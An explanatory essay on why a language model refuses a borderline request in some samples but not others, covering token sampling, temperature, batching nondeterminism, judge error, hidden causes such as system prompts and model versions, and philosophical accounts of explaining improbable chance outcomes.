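# Explaining why one sampled output of a language model lacked a behaviour

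## How a language model comes to refuse on some samples and not others

A language model is a program that writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word, or punctuation mark. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and most chat systems then use a random number to pick one, so the same prompt can produce different replies. Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a crime. On some prompts, a model refuses in some replies and not in others.

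Suppose someone sends a model the same borderline request five times and wants to know why it refused the first four times but answered the fifth. Such cases are fairly common. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) found that between 18 and 28% of 876 harmful prompts, depending on the model, drew different verdicts when only the random numbers and one sampling setting varied. It is hard to say what would count as an explanation, because all five replies came from the same model with the same prompt and settings.

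Each complete reply to a prompt is a sample, and most users see only one. The model doesn't write every refusal itself. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Fable 5.1 runs with safety classifiers, separate filters that can also decline a request. This section covers only the refusals a model writes token by token, because there the random choice of a token can determine whether the model refuses.

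### One token at a time

At any point in a reply, the model works from the prefix, which is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on randomness in AI systems, describes generation as a loop of scoring the possible next tokens, choosing one, and appending it to the prefix.

The scoring is the forward pass, in which the prefix goes through the network's long series of multiplications and additions. Out come the logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax formula turns logits into probabilities:

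```
P(token i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)
```

Here z_i is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a positive sampling setting that is not part of the network. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the values add up to 1. The result is the next-token distribution.

The sampler then draws one token from this distribution. It can do this by dividing the line from 0 to 1 into segments, one per token, each as long as that token's probability. It generates a random number between 0 and 1 and selects the token whose segment contains that number. The selected token is added to the prefix, and the loop repeats until the sampler draws a token that marks the end of the reply. The resulting sequence of tokens is the run. A single draw can change everything after it, because every later distribution depends on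 a prefix that includes the drawn token.

The randomness comes from sampling the token, since the forward pass yields the same logits whenever the prefix and the network are the same. Some networks do use randomness during training (dropout, which zeroes a random part of the network's internal signals), but Hydari and Iqbal note that standard practice switches this off once the model is in use. Simmons (2025), in *Heads or Tails*, formally separates the two steps by treating a language model as a next-token distribution plus a sampling function that takes the distribution and a random number and returns a token. The whole output is then a deterministic function of the prompt and the random numbers.

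In practice the numbers come from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm whose entire stream of numbers follows from one starting value, the seed. Hydari and Iqbal supply a script that loads two copies of GPT-2, a small and old OpenAI model, starts a generator for each copy from the same seed, and checks that the two outputs match over 40 tokens. Under controlled conditions they do, although the tokens are still draws from a distribution. (Whether citing the random number would explain a missing refusal is another matter.)

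On real servers, the same prefix yields only approximately the same logits. Providers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round as they go, a different order can give a slightly different sum. Varying batch size is the largest source of such differences, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran the same questions 50 times alongside changing batches of other questions and recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at every step. About 90% of those probabilities varied by less than 0.01% over the 50 runs, and about 1% varied by as much as 5%.

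This steadiness is a little less reassuring than it sounds, because most of the steady probabilities were close to 0, where softmax shrinks any disturbance. The probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 moved the most, and a reply that could go either way depends on probabilities in that range. Still, if a token's probability falls from 0.70 to 0.69, the outcome changes only when the random number lands between those two values, so the random draw accounts for nearly all of the difference between samples.

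### A worked example

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens is too large to follow by hand, so this example uses a toy model whose reply to the borderline request starts with either "I" (probability 0.7) or "Okay" (probability 0.3). The pair is loosely realistic. *SDialog* (2025), which presents a toolkit for building and inspecting dialogue systems, reports that "I" is typically the first token of a refusal. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested one small model on a standard set of harmful prompts, without random draws. Of its 91 refusals, 87 began "I'm sorry, but I".

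Every prefix has a refusal probability, the chance that the finished output will be a refusal given the text so far. In the toy model, it is 0.9 after "I" and 0.4 after "Okay". The token after "Okay" is "but" with probability 0.4, which raises the refusal probability to 0.85 ("Okay, but I can't help with that"). It is "so" with probability 0.6, which lowers the refusal probability to 0.1.

The refusal probability of a prefix is the average of the refusal probabilities after each possible next token, weighted by that token's probability. After "Okay", this average is 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.4. For the prompt alone, it is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75.

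| Opening | Probability of the opening | Refusal probability after it | Share of all samples that open so and refuse | Share that open so and do not refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.630 | 0.070 |
| "Okay but" | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.102 | 0.018 |
| "Okay so" | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.018 | 0.162 |
| All | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.750 | 0.250 |

The puzzling fifth reply began "Okay so" and did not refuse. On the line from 0 to 1, where "I" covers the stretch up to 0.7 and "Okay" covers the rest, its first random number was 0.7 or more. The last column shows that this is the most common kind of non-refusal, with about 65% of the samples without a refusal opening this way. The sender's batch was not unusual either, since with a refusal probability of 0.75, the chance that exactly one of five replies fails to refuse is about 40%.

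Neither first token determines whether the reply is a refusal. A reply that starts with "I" may continue "I can explain that", and one that starts with "Okay" may still decline. Howard and colleagues found that 4.3% of the refusals missed by their list of stock opening phrases began as if complying and declined later.

An outside observer would not know that the refusal probability from the prompt is 0.75, but could estimate it by sending the prompt many times and calculating the share of refusals (the refusal rate). Five samples give a poor estimate, here 0.8. An estimate from a thousand samples would usually be within three percentage points of 0.75.

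The toy model also leaves out the chain of thought, the reasoning text that many current models write before the reply the user sees. The sampler draws those tokens in the same way as the reply's. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) note in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that a plain chat model's first generated tokens are already the start of the answer, whereas in a reasoning model the outcome can develop anywhere along the chain of thought. Some of the reasoning texts they collected do begin "Okay, so". In their examples that opening led sometimes to refusal and sometimes to compliance, depending on the rest of the sentence, so two tokens affect the outcome more in the toy model than they would in a real one.

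### What temperature does to the first token

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the logits at the toy model's first step can be 0.85 for "I" and 0 for "Okay". At temperature 1, these give the probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 above. Halving the temperature doubles the gap between the scaled logits to 1.7, which raises the probability of "I" to about 0.85. If the temperature is doubled instead, the gap halves and the probability falls to about 0.60. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "I" approaches 1.

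Softmax is undefined at a temperature of 0, because the formula divides by the temperature. Systems that accept a temperature of 0 usually switch to greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step and uses no random number. The toy model would then always begin with "I". Its refusal probability from the prompt would be either 1 or 0, because greedy decoding leaves only one continuation, which either refuses or does not. It would not be 0.9, since that figure averages over everything that can come after "I" at temperature 1. Similarly, the first token's probabilities are not enough to calculate the refusal probability at temperature 2, because the temperature also changes the probabilities for every later token.

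The effect measured on real models is in the same direction as in the example, but fairly mild. Howard and colleagues took prompts that seven models refused under greedy decoding and sampled replies at temperature 2, with a filter against incoherent text. On average, 91.9% of the samples were still refusals.

Other settings cut down the distribution before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, then rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. In the toy model, setting p to 0.7 or below removes "Okay" and makes the puzzling sample impossible, while setting it to 0.8 leaves the first step unchanged. Users cannot always change these settings. Claude 5 Sonnet ignores temperature, top-p and top-k, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, though it may well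 still draw tokens as before.

### What the missing refusal leaves open

Unlike refusals, which look alike, other texts have little in common, and there are a great many of them. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 different sequences of only 20 tokens. The 0.25 in the worked example covers full answers, vague answers, answers to some easier question, requests for more detail, and nonsense. A reader who knows only that the model did not refuse knows almost nothing about which of these it produced.

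Which replies count as refusals is partly a choice. Larsen sorted replies into refusals, partial answers with caveats or warnings, and full compliance. In 20 tries, one request for copyrighted content drew 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full answers. Its refusal rate is 65% if partial answers count as refusals and 10% if they don't. Yamaguchi and colleagues instead used a scale from 0 to 1 that also reflects how specific and convincing the reply is. Any figure such as 0.75 depends on a rule for classifying or scoring replies.

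### Three questions in one

Even with the rule fixed, "why did it not refuse?" can mean at least three things.

The question can be about a single event, namely why this particular sample lacked a refusal. The prompt, the network and the settings were the same for all five replies, so they cannot alone explain why the fifth did not refuse when the other four did. The replies differed in the random draws made during sampling and the text that resulted from them.

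The question can also be why the refusal probability is 0.75 and not 1. That question concerns the model and the prompt, and hardly concerns the fifth reply. An answer might mention the model's training, the wording of the request or the temperature, and it would still hold if all five replies had been refusals. A single sample is weak evidence about the probability, since a model with a refusal probability of 0.95 will also sometimes fail to refuse. People still draw conclusions about the probability from one sample. For *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed thirteen researchers who work with language models, and the interviewees warned that one output can give a misleading picture of how a model behaves. One of them had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand, hundreds of times, to see the rare replies before she had a way to automate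 the job.

The question can also mean where in this run the refusal was lost. The fifth reply's refusal probability started at 0.75. Sampling "Okay" lowered it to 0.4, sampling "so" lowered it to 0.1, and it fell to zero somewhere in the text that followed. A different sample without a refusal might have started with "I". Its refusal probability would have risen to 0.9 after that first token and fallen later. Both samples have the same refusal probability given the prompt, 0.75, and the same explanation for it, but they lost the refusal at different points.

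## Telling a chance outcome from a hidden cause

Attributing the missing refusal to random sampling assumes that all five replies came from the same model, with the same prompt and settings, which often nobody has checked. The provider may have replaced the model between the fourth and fifth replies, or the fifth may have been a polite refusal that the user misread. In either case, chance would be the wrong explanation, even if it fit the numbers well.

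### Homogeneous reference classes

Philosophers of science faced the same difficulty when they tried to assign a probability to a single event. A man belongs to many classes (Americans, 42-year-olds, steeplejacks, people with advanced lung cancer), and the ten-year survival rate differs from one to the next. In *Statistical Explanation*, first drafted in 1964, Wesley Salmon proposed using the broadest homogeneous class.

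Take A to be a reference class, such as all the samples a model would give for one prompt, and B an attribute, such as being a refusal. P(A, B) is the long-run share of A's members that have B. Now split A by some further property C. The property is statistically relevant to B within A if

```
P(A and C, B) ≠ P(A, B)
```

and A is homogeneous for B if no such C exists. One restriction keeps the definition from being empty. C has to be a property that someone could establish without already knowing which members have B. Otherwise "replies that did not refuse" would split any class that contains both kinds.

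Real classes are often not truly homogeneous. Salmon calls a class epistemically homogeneous when people suspect that some property would split it but do not know which. He calls it practically homogeneous when they know what would split it but finding out is too much trouble. Coin tosses are practically homogeneous, because someone with enough detail about each toss could predict heads or tails. His candidate for a truly homogeneous class comes from radioactive decay, where no known property picks out the atoms that will decay first.

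Carl Hempel, whose account of explanation Salmon was criticising, proposed a similar rule called the requirement of maximal specificity. If an explanation places an event in a class F, where the outcome has probability r, then the outcome must also have probability r in any narrower class to which the event belongs according to what people accept at the time. (Hempel exempts cases where the narrower probability follows from mathematics alone, as it does for the members of F that had the outcome.) Because the rule depends on what people know, a sender who has not heard that the provider updated the model can satisfy it with the figure 0.75, even if the update was the reason for the fifth reply. Calling that reply a chance outcome requires Salmon's stronger condition, that no further fact available before the draw would change the refusal probability.

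Salmon also measures how far a class falls short. Give each member the probability that holds in its own homogeneous subclass, take the variance of those probabilities, and multiply by 4 so that the result runs from 0 to 1. Here are three ways of arriving at the worked example's 0.75:

| How the samples arise | Refusal probability within each group | Degree of inhomogeneity |
|---|---|---|
| All under the same conditions | 0.75 | 0 |
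| Half under one system prompt, half under another | 1 and 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Three quarters from a version that always refuses, a quarter from one that never does | 1 and 0 | 0.75 |

All three produce a refusal rate of 0.75 over many samples, so we cannot tell them apart by the rate alone. In the bottom row, no sample is a chance outcome once we know which version produced it.

### An unusually clean case

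The prefix, the network's weights and the sampler settings determine a language model's next-token distribution, and someone who runs an open model on their own machine can keep all three constant. The refusal probability then doesn't depend on the time of day or the number of earlier tries. By contrast, a doctor who wonders why one infection cleared up and another did not faces an open-ended list of possible differences.

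In the toy model, samples that open with "Okay" refuse less often than those that open with "I", so the opening is statistically relevant. But the opening doesn't exist until the model samples the first token, so it doesn't count against the homogeneity of the class at the prompt. Samples that continue from the prompt plus a given opening form a new class.

The seed is a harder case because it exists before the first draw. The toy model's seeds divide into those that give a first number below 0.7 and those that don't, so strictly, samples from a pseudo-random generator are only practically homogeneous, like coin tosses. This seldom matters, because with a good generator no simple property of the seed, such as being even, correlates with high or low numbers, and users of commercial services usually don't see the seed. It seems reasonable to count the random numbers as part of the draw, so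 that "before the draw" covers the prefix, the weights and the settings. The fifth reply's missing refusal is then a chance outcome with probability 0.25, provided the conditions were the same.

### Differences the sender cannot see

The text a user types is only part of the prefix. Many services put a system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, in front of it, and the user can't tell when that prompt changes. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on requests for help with protein research and tried four alternative system prompts on five of them. Among those five, refusal rates moved by at most 6.7 percentage points for Anthropic's models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the others.

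A change that looks trivial can have an even larger effect. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 had to choose between a gamble and a sure option. On one task, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble was listed first and 1% of the time when the sure option was. Someone who pooled the two versions would see a refusal rate of about 45% and might well conclude that the model was undecided.

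How a model is accessed can also affect whether a behaviour appears. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) had models rate a pseudo-scientific claim. Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 runs on the website and in none through the programming interface, although the version was the same. The runs do not show which difference between the two routes caused the refusals, though a website may well add its own instructions.

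A change of model version can also be the hidden cause. In *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well models simulate environments, Claude Fable 5 refused 80% of the items and Claude Fable 5.1 refused 41%. Claude Opus 5 refused 64% and Claude Opus 5.5 refused 41%. These models have different names, so a careful user would know which one had answered. But Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, point out that providers may also release a new version under an old name. OpenAI returns a "system fingerprint" with each reply, partly so that users can track such changes.

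Some refusals come from a separate safety filter rather than from sampling. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) found that refusals from Claude Fable 5.1, which has such filters, came back as a status code with no text. The same forty digits drew no refusals when written compactly and a 44% refusal rate when written with spaces, which suggests that the decision depends on the prompt and not on the output. The *GlobeBench* refusals carried the same kind of status code, so the gap between versions there may be due to different filters. If a filter blocked the first four requests and let the fifth through, sampling did not cause the difference.

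### How much measured instability is chance

Temperature is also a cause, since it reshapes the next-token distribution. This affects how to read Larsen's study, the fullest measurement of unstable refusals so far. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests, 491 from AdvBench and 385 from HarmBench, two standard test sets, to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request with five seeds at each of four temperatures, giving 20 replies per request from each model and 70,080 in all. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. The table, from the October 2026 version of the study, gives the percentage of requests whose label changed at least once.

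| Model | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | All 20 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9 | 9.9 | 11.3 | 12.6 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 23.6 | 27.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2 | 15.4 | 20.1 | 22.8 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 27.7 |

The headline figure of 18 to 28% comes from the last column, which mixes chance with a known cause, the change in temperature. If the model refused a prompt at temperature 0 and answered it at temperature 1, the two replies came from different distributions. The columns for a single temperature are the better guide to chance because only the seed was meant to vary within them. At temperature 1, the figures range from about 12 to 24%.

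The difference between columns does not isolate the effect of temperature, because a label has more opportunities to change in twenty replies than in five. A prompt with a refusal probability of 0.95 at every temperature would produce at least one non-refusal in 23% of sets of five replies and in 64% of sets of twenty.

Three labels also allow more changes than two. If the only question is whether the refusal was missing, partial answers count as non-refusals, and the four-model average over all 20 replies drops from 24.9% to 17.8%. If partial answers count as refusals instead, the average is 11.4%.

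The instability is also concentrated in a few kinds of request. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 labels agree. By that standard, 89% of the 112 requests involving copyright were unstable, against 22% of those about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. The categories are rough because they are based on keywords in the prompts. Larsen suggests the models are uncertain whether reproducing copyrighted text counts as harm. Whatever the reason, an average over all 876 prompts is a poor guide to any one of them. Most prompts never changed label, and a missing refusal on one of those would be a much better reason to suspect a hidden cause than a missing refusal on a request for song lyrics.

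### Flips without a random draw

These models used greedy decoding at temperature 0, yet between 5 and 12% of prompts still changed label. Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so the changes must come from the arithmetic or from the judge.

Joshi and colleagues illustrate the arithmetic with a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and". If "eggs" has probability 0.500 and "butter" 0.499, a rounding difference can reverse their order. Greedy decoding then picks the other word, and the rest of the output may change. Engineers at Thinking Machines Lab, in a post that Willison (2025) quotes, say the effect occurs on ordinary processors as well as graphics chips.

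Repeated greedy runs of the same prompt often produce different text. In Larsen's data, all five greedy replies matched character for character on 73% of prompts for Llama 3.1 and 18% for Qwen 2.5. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that at most 1 in 100 greedy replies was identical across two runs, and that the replies that differed typically matched for their first 390 to 522 characters. Most such differences do not change the verdict. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reported that 12 to 58% of greedy replies repeated exactly, but only 1.0 to 4.3% of verdicts flipped.

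*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) is the most direct test of whether batching can remove a refusal. Three small models answered the same prompts at temperature 0 in batches of different sizes, and an automatic scorer found changed labels on 0.51% of the safety prompts. Kadadekar then read 63 candidate changes and judged only 17 to be genuine. Most of the others were refusals in different words. This lowered the estimated rate for the whole set to about 0.16%. Kadadekar also ran 55 of the suspicious cases through the serving software in two modes. In the standard mode 22 labels flipped, but none did in a mode that keeps the order of additions the same whatever the batch size.

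That last comparison is good evidence that batching caused those 22 flips. But it covers only one software setup and models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, so the 0.16% is not an estimate for large commercial systems. Flips can also have other causes. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) sent requests one at a time and examined what happens when a server reuses stored calculations for a prefix it has already processed. Reuse changes how many tokens the network handles in one pass, which can also affect the rounding.

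How much a small disturbance in the computation matters depends on the temperature. In the toy model at temperature 1, a disturbance that lowers the probability of "I" from 0.70 to 0.69 lowers the refusal probability from 0.75 to 0.745. If half of the samples met that disturbance, the class would have a degree of inhomogeneity of 0.000025, so it would be homogeneous for any practical purpose. At temperature 0 there is no random draw, so a difference in the computation fully explains any change in wording, and the outcome is a matter of chance only to someone who cannot see the server.

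The same disturbances complicate checking an output by rerunning the prompt with the old seed. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) notes that vLLM, the serving program it used, does not exactly reproduce seeded samples when it batches requests. A rerun that doesn't match is therefore weak evidence that someone changed the prompt or the model.

### Errors by the judge

A judge, in these studies, is usually another language model that reads each reply and labels it. Larsen had a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, relabel the replies of two of the four models, and the two judges agreed on 89.1% of about 35,000 replies. Since most replies were refusals, two judges who guessed at random in the right proportions would have agreed on about 71%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond luck by the most there could be:

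```
κ = (0.891 − 0.712) / (1 − 0.712) = 0.62
```

A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement. The Llama judge labelled 2,520 replies as refusals when the Claude judge did not, while the reverse happened only 203 times. For these replies, whether a refusal is missing depends on which judge is used.

A judge model can also give the same text different labels. The Claude judge ran at its default temperature of 1, so its labels were sampled too. Larsen looked at prompts whose five greedy replies were identical character for character, where any change of label must have come from the judge. The label changed on 1 of 643 such prompts for Llama and on 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5. The judge therefore caused at least 9 of Qwen's 81 flips at temperature 0. The true number may be higher, since the check works only where all five replies match.

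When Larsen kept only the replies on which both judges agreed, the share of prompts with a flip fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen cautions against attributing this drop to judge error, because a model whose behaviour varies between samples also produces borderline replies.

Across studies, the judge's instructions matter more than its random errors. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) gave one judge twelve differently worded prompts, and the share of DeepSeek V3's replies that it labelled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Someone with a single puzzling reply can address this problem more easily than these studies could, by reading the reply.

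### Larger models

Larsen's models are small by the standards of late 2026, and measurements on larger models are less complete. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, first took 100 samples per prompt from one model at each of several temperatures, then compared four models, including GPT-4o. In the first round, 5.5% of samples were failures at temperature 0 and 7.6% at temperature 1. Broadwater treats the failures as random events, but these percentages are averages over prompts. An average of 5.5% could mean that every prompt failed occasionally or that a few prompts failed every time. In the second case the failures would not be due to chance, and at temperature 0 that case may be more likely.

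Weidener and colleagues took five samples per prompt at temperature 0.7, and their comparison of successive Claude models distinguishes chance from a hidden cause. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 each refused 75.0% of the time, the same figure as in the worked example. Pairing each sample from one model with a sample from the other on the same prompt gave 703 pairs. If every prompt had a refusal probability of 0.75, one model would have refused and the other complied in about 264 pairs (37.5%), but this happened in only 6. So nearly every prompt must have had a refusal probability close to 0 or 1, and the 75% was roughly the share of prompts that the models almost always refused. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 differed in 113 pairs, and the newer model was the one that refused in 112 of them. If a user moved from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 and saw a different outcome on the same prompt, the change of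 model would have been the likely cause, with chance playing very little part.

These models may be unrepresentative. Almost all of Anthropic's refusals in the study cited the same reason, and the study suggests that a filter using a few fixed templates may be responsible. GPT-5.1 Chat looks more like the toy model. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, it refused the same prompt in 6 of 20 runs and later in 3 of 20, and it also refused on only some runs at temperature 0. The drop from 6 to 3 could be chance, since two sets of 20 draws from the same distribution would often differ by that much.

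### What a few samples can rule out

If a model refuses a prompt with probability 0.75, five samples will all be refusals about 24% of the time (0.75^5). Someone who saw those five refusals might conclude that the model always refuses, and then look for a special cause when the sixth reply complied.

A general bound follows from the same arithmetic. If a behaviour has probability p, the chance of not seeing it in n independent samples is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest p that the observations do not rule out at the 95% level:

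```
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n
```

The 3/n approximation works because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost 3. After 1,000 refusals in a row, the probability of a non-refusal could still be 0.3%, and after 20 it could be about 14%. For five samples 3/n is too crude, and the exact formula gives 45%.

The bound applies to a prompt only if all the samples come from that prompt. Weidener and colleagues put 15 plainly harmful requests to each model five times, and seven models refused all 75 times. By the interval used in their paper, that is compatible with a true average refusal rate as low as 95.1%. Any one request has only five refusals, so the bound still allows a non-refusal rate of up to 45% for that request.

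Detecting a hidden cause requires comparing two sets of samples, and the number needed depends on the size of the effect. If swapping two options takes refusals from 89% to 1%, five samples in each order will usually reveal it. If an altered system prompt lowers the refusal rate from 75% to 65%, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level requires about 330 samples per condition. The sender with five replies has too few to rule out an effect of that size.

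### Rare non-refusals at scale

A behaviour that never shows up in testing can still become likely once many people use a model, without anything having changed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from what they call a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled output for that query shows a given behaviour. If n queries have probabilities p₁ to pₙ and each produces one output, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is

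```
1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)
```

With a probability of 0.001 for every query, this comes to about 10% for 100 queries and more than 99.99% for 10,000.

The probabilities differ greatly between queries, and a few high ones often contribute most of the risk. A small test is unlikely to include them, so Jones and colleagues estimate the highest probabilities from those seen in the test. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Based on extreme-value theory, the mathematics of maxima, they expect the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score to fall in a straight line as the score rises in the tail. They fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to estimate the score that only one query in n should exceed.

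The researchers tested this forecasting method on machine-written requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances, using two Claude models from 2024 and the base versions of both. When they used a test of 900 queries to forecast the risk for 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, the forecast for the single worst query was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. A factor of ten is a wide margin. The method fits a line through ten points, so its forecasts depend heavily on which queries happened to be in the test. It also assumes that real users send the same kinds of query as the testers. Most of the experiments measured the probability of a particular harmful text instead of sampling whole replies.

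The explanation for a single missing refusal depends as much on how the probability of non-refusal is spread across prompts as on the overall probability. If each of a thousand prompts has a 0.001 chance of a non-refusal, there is a 63% chance of at least one. The overall chance is the same if one prompt has a 0.63 chance and the others have none. In the first case, the prompt that lost its refusal is no different from the rest, so a search for what was special about it will turn up nothing. In the second, something about the prompt makes a non-refusal much more likely. Sending the prompt another 100 times would usually show which case it is, since there would be no further non-refusals about nine times in ten in the first case and around 63 of them in the second.

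## Whether an improbable single outcome can be explained

Suppose the sender has looked for a hidden cause and ruled it out. The same model produced all five replies from the same prompt and settings, and the fifth lacked a refusal by chance. It is tempting to say that the fifth reply therefore has no explanation. The argument goes like this:

1. The fifth reply had a probability of only 0.25 of not being a refusal.
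2. Everything relevant before the first draw (the prompt, the network and the settings) was compatible with a refusal.
3. To explain an outcome is to show that it was to be expected, given what came before.
4. Nothing that came before gave reason to expect a reply without a refusal, so nothing explains it.

The worked example makes the first two premises true by construction, so the argument depends on the third, that explaining an outcome requires showing it was to be expected. Philosophers of science have disagreed about that premise since the 1960s. On the strictest reading, "to be expected" means "certain", so the four refusals have no explanation either, because their probability was only 0.75.

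### Hempel's demand for a high probability

Hempel accepted a more moderate version. He wrote in 1965 that an acceptable answer to a why-question "must offer information which shows that X was to be expected", a passage that Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, quotes and disputes. Hempel's ideal was a deduction, in which strict laws and facts about the case together entail the event. Where the only laws are statistical, his inductive-statistical model asks for high probability instead:

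```
The probability that an F is a G is r, with r close to 1.
x is an F.
=========================================== (supports to degree r)
x is a G.
```

In Hempel's example, John Jones recovers quickly from a streptococcus infection after taking penicillin. Almost all such infections clear up quickly after penicillin, so Jones's recovery was to be expected. If he had been one of the few who stayed ill, Hempel's model would not have explained why.

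Hempel's model can explain why an outcome did not occur, as long as its absence was probable. Railton illustrates the model with swollen lymph glands, which about 99% of people with infectious mononucleosis get. If this is a real law of chance, the model explains the swelling when it occurs but cannot explain its absence. Now suppose Jones has had the disease before without any swelling, and such patients have a 0.9 probability of avoiding swelling again. The model then explains why Jones's glands did not swell, but could not have explained it if they had.

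In the worked example, the missing refusal had a probability of 0.25, so on Hempel's model nothing explains it. The four refusals may have no explanation either, since Hempel asked for a probability "fairly close to 1" and their probability of 0.75 is arguably too low.

High probability is also not enough for an explanation. Some of Salmon's examples show this with events that did not happen. A man takes his wife's birth control pills for a year and does not become pregnant. Another man stands in Times Square moaning to keep wild tigers away, and no tigers come. Both outcomes were likely, but they would have been just as likely without the pills or the moaning. Most things do not happen most of the time, so it is easy to credit an absence to whatever came before it. If a user adds "please" to a request and the model does not refuse, "please" helps explain the lack of a refusal only if it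 changes the probability of one.

### One explanation for both outcomes

In 1969, Richard Jeffrey rejected the demand for high probability in all but extreme cases. Mellor's *Probable Explanation* (1976) quotes one of his examples in order to attack it, and that example happens to have the same numbers as the toy model. Someone tosses a fair coin twice. The probability of at least one head is 0.75, and of none, 0.25. To explain getting at least one head, Jeffrey would point out that the tosses are independent and that each has an even chance of heads. He would explain getting no heads in the same way, adding only that the improbable thing had happened. He considered the two explanations equally strong.

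According to Jeffrey, the explanation gives an understanding of the process, and "the explanation is the same no matter what the outcome". He found it strained to speak of knowing why a chance process gave one result, except in what he called beautiful cases, where the probability is so high that people can act as if it were 1. On this view, someone who understands the sampling and knows the probabilities understands the missing refusal in the fifth reply just as well as the four refusals. If the sender still asks why the refusal was missing, the answer is "by chance".

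Railton thought the exception for beautiful cases was a mistake. Suppose a wheel of fortune has 99 red stops and one black one. If understanding the wheel explains a red result, it should explain a black result equally well. Hempel's view is also odd because the wheel can land on red only by landing on a particular red stop, and each red stop is as improbable as the black one.

Salmon replaced high probability with relevance. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* sets out his statistical-relevance model, an explanation of why a member of class A has attribute B consists of three pieces of information:

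- the probability of B in A as a whole;
- a division of A into homogeneous classes (ones that no further relevant factor would split), with the probability of B in each;
- the class to which this member belongs.

The last probability need not be high, or even higher than the one for A as a whole. Suppose half of the requests a service receives are harmless ones that the model never refuses, and the other half are copies of the borderline request. The probability of a reply without a refusal is then 0.625 overall, 1 for the harmless requests and 0.25 for the borderline ones. On this account, these three probabilities and the fact that the fifth reply answered a borderline request explain why it didn't contain a refusal. That sounds odd, because a borderline request makes a refusal more likely, and because the same explanation would apply to the four replies that did refuse.

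Salmon knew that many people would find this unintuitive. The encyclopedia defends the idea behind it with the example of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. If only the toss and the bias affect the result, then citing both leaves nothing out, whether the coin lands heads or tails. The same is true of citing the toy model's prompt, network and settings.

### Railton's chance mechanism

One complaint about Salmon's model is that a list of probabilities doesn't show how the outcome came about. Railton wanted an explanation to describe the mechanism, and his main example is the decay of a uranium-238 nucleus. These nuclei last 6.5 billion years on average, so the chance that a given one will decay within a year is about 1 in 6.5 billion. In classical physics this decay would be impossible, because the particle that escapes has an energy of about 4.2 million electronvolts and the barrier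 around the nucleus is 24.2 million electronvolts high. In quantum mechanics, the particle has a tiny chance of getting through.

Railton first derives from the theory a law that every uranium-238 nucleus, if left undisturbed, has probability 1 − exp(−λt) of decaying in any period of length t, where λ is the isotope's decay constant. He then adds that this nucleus was undisturbed uranium-238, and deduces that it had that probability of decaying. He ends with a remark in brackets, "(and it did)", which does not follow from anything before it. Railton thought the remark belonged in the explanation because an explanation is an account of what happened and need not be an argument that it had to happen. In his view, asking for a reason why one possibility came about instead of another is asking for "chances without chance".

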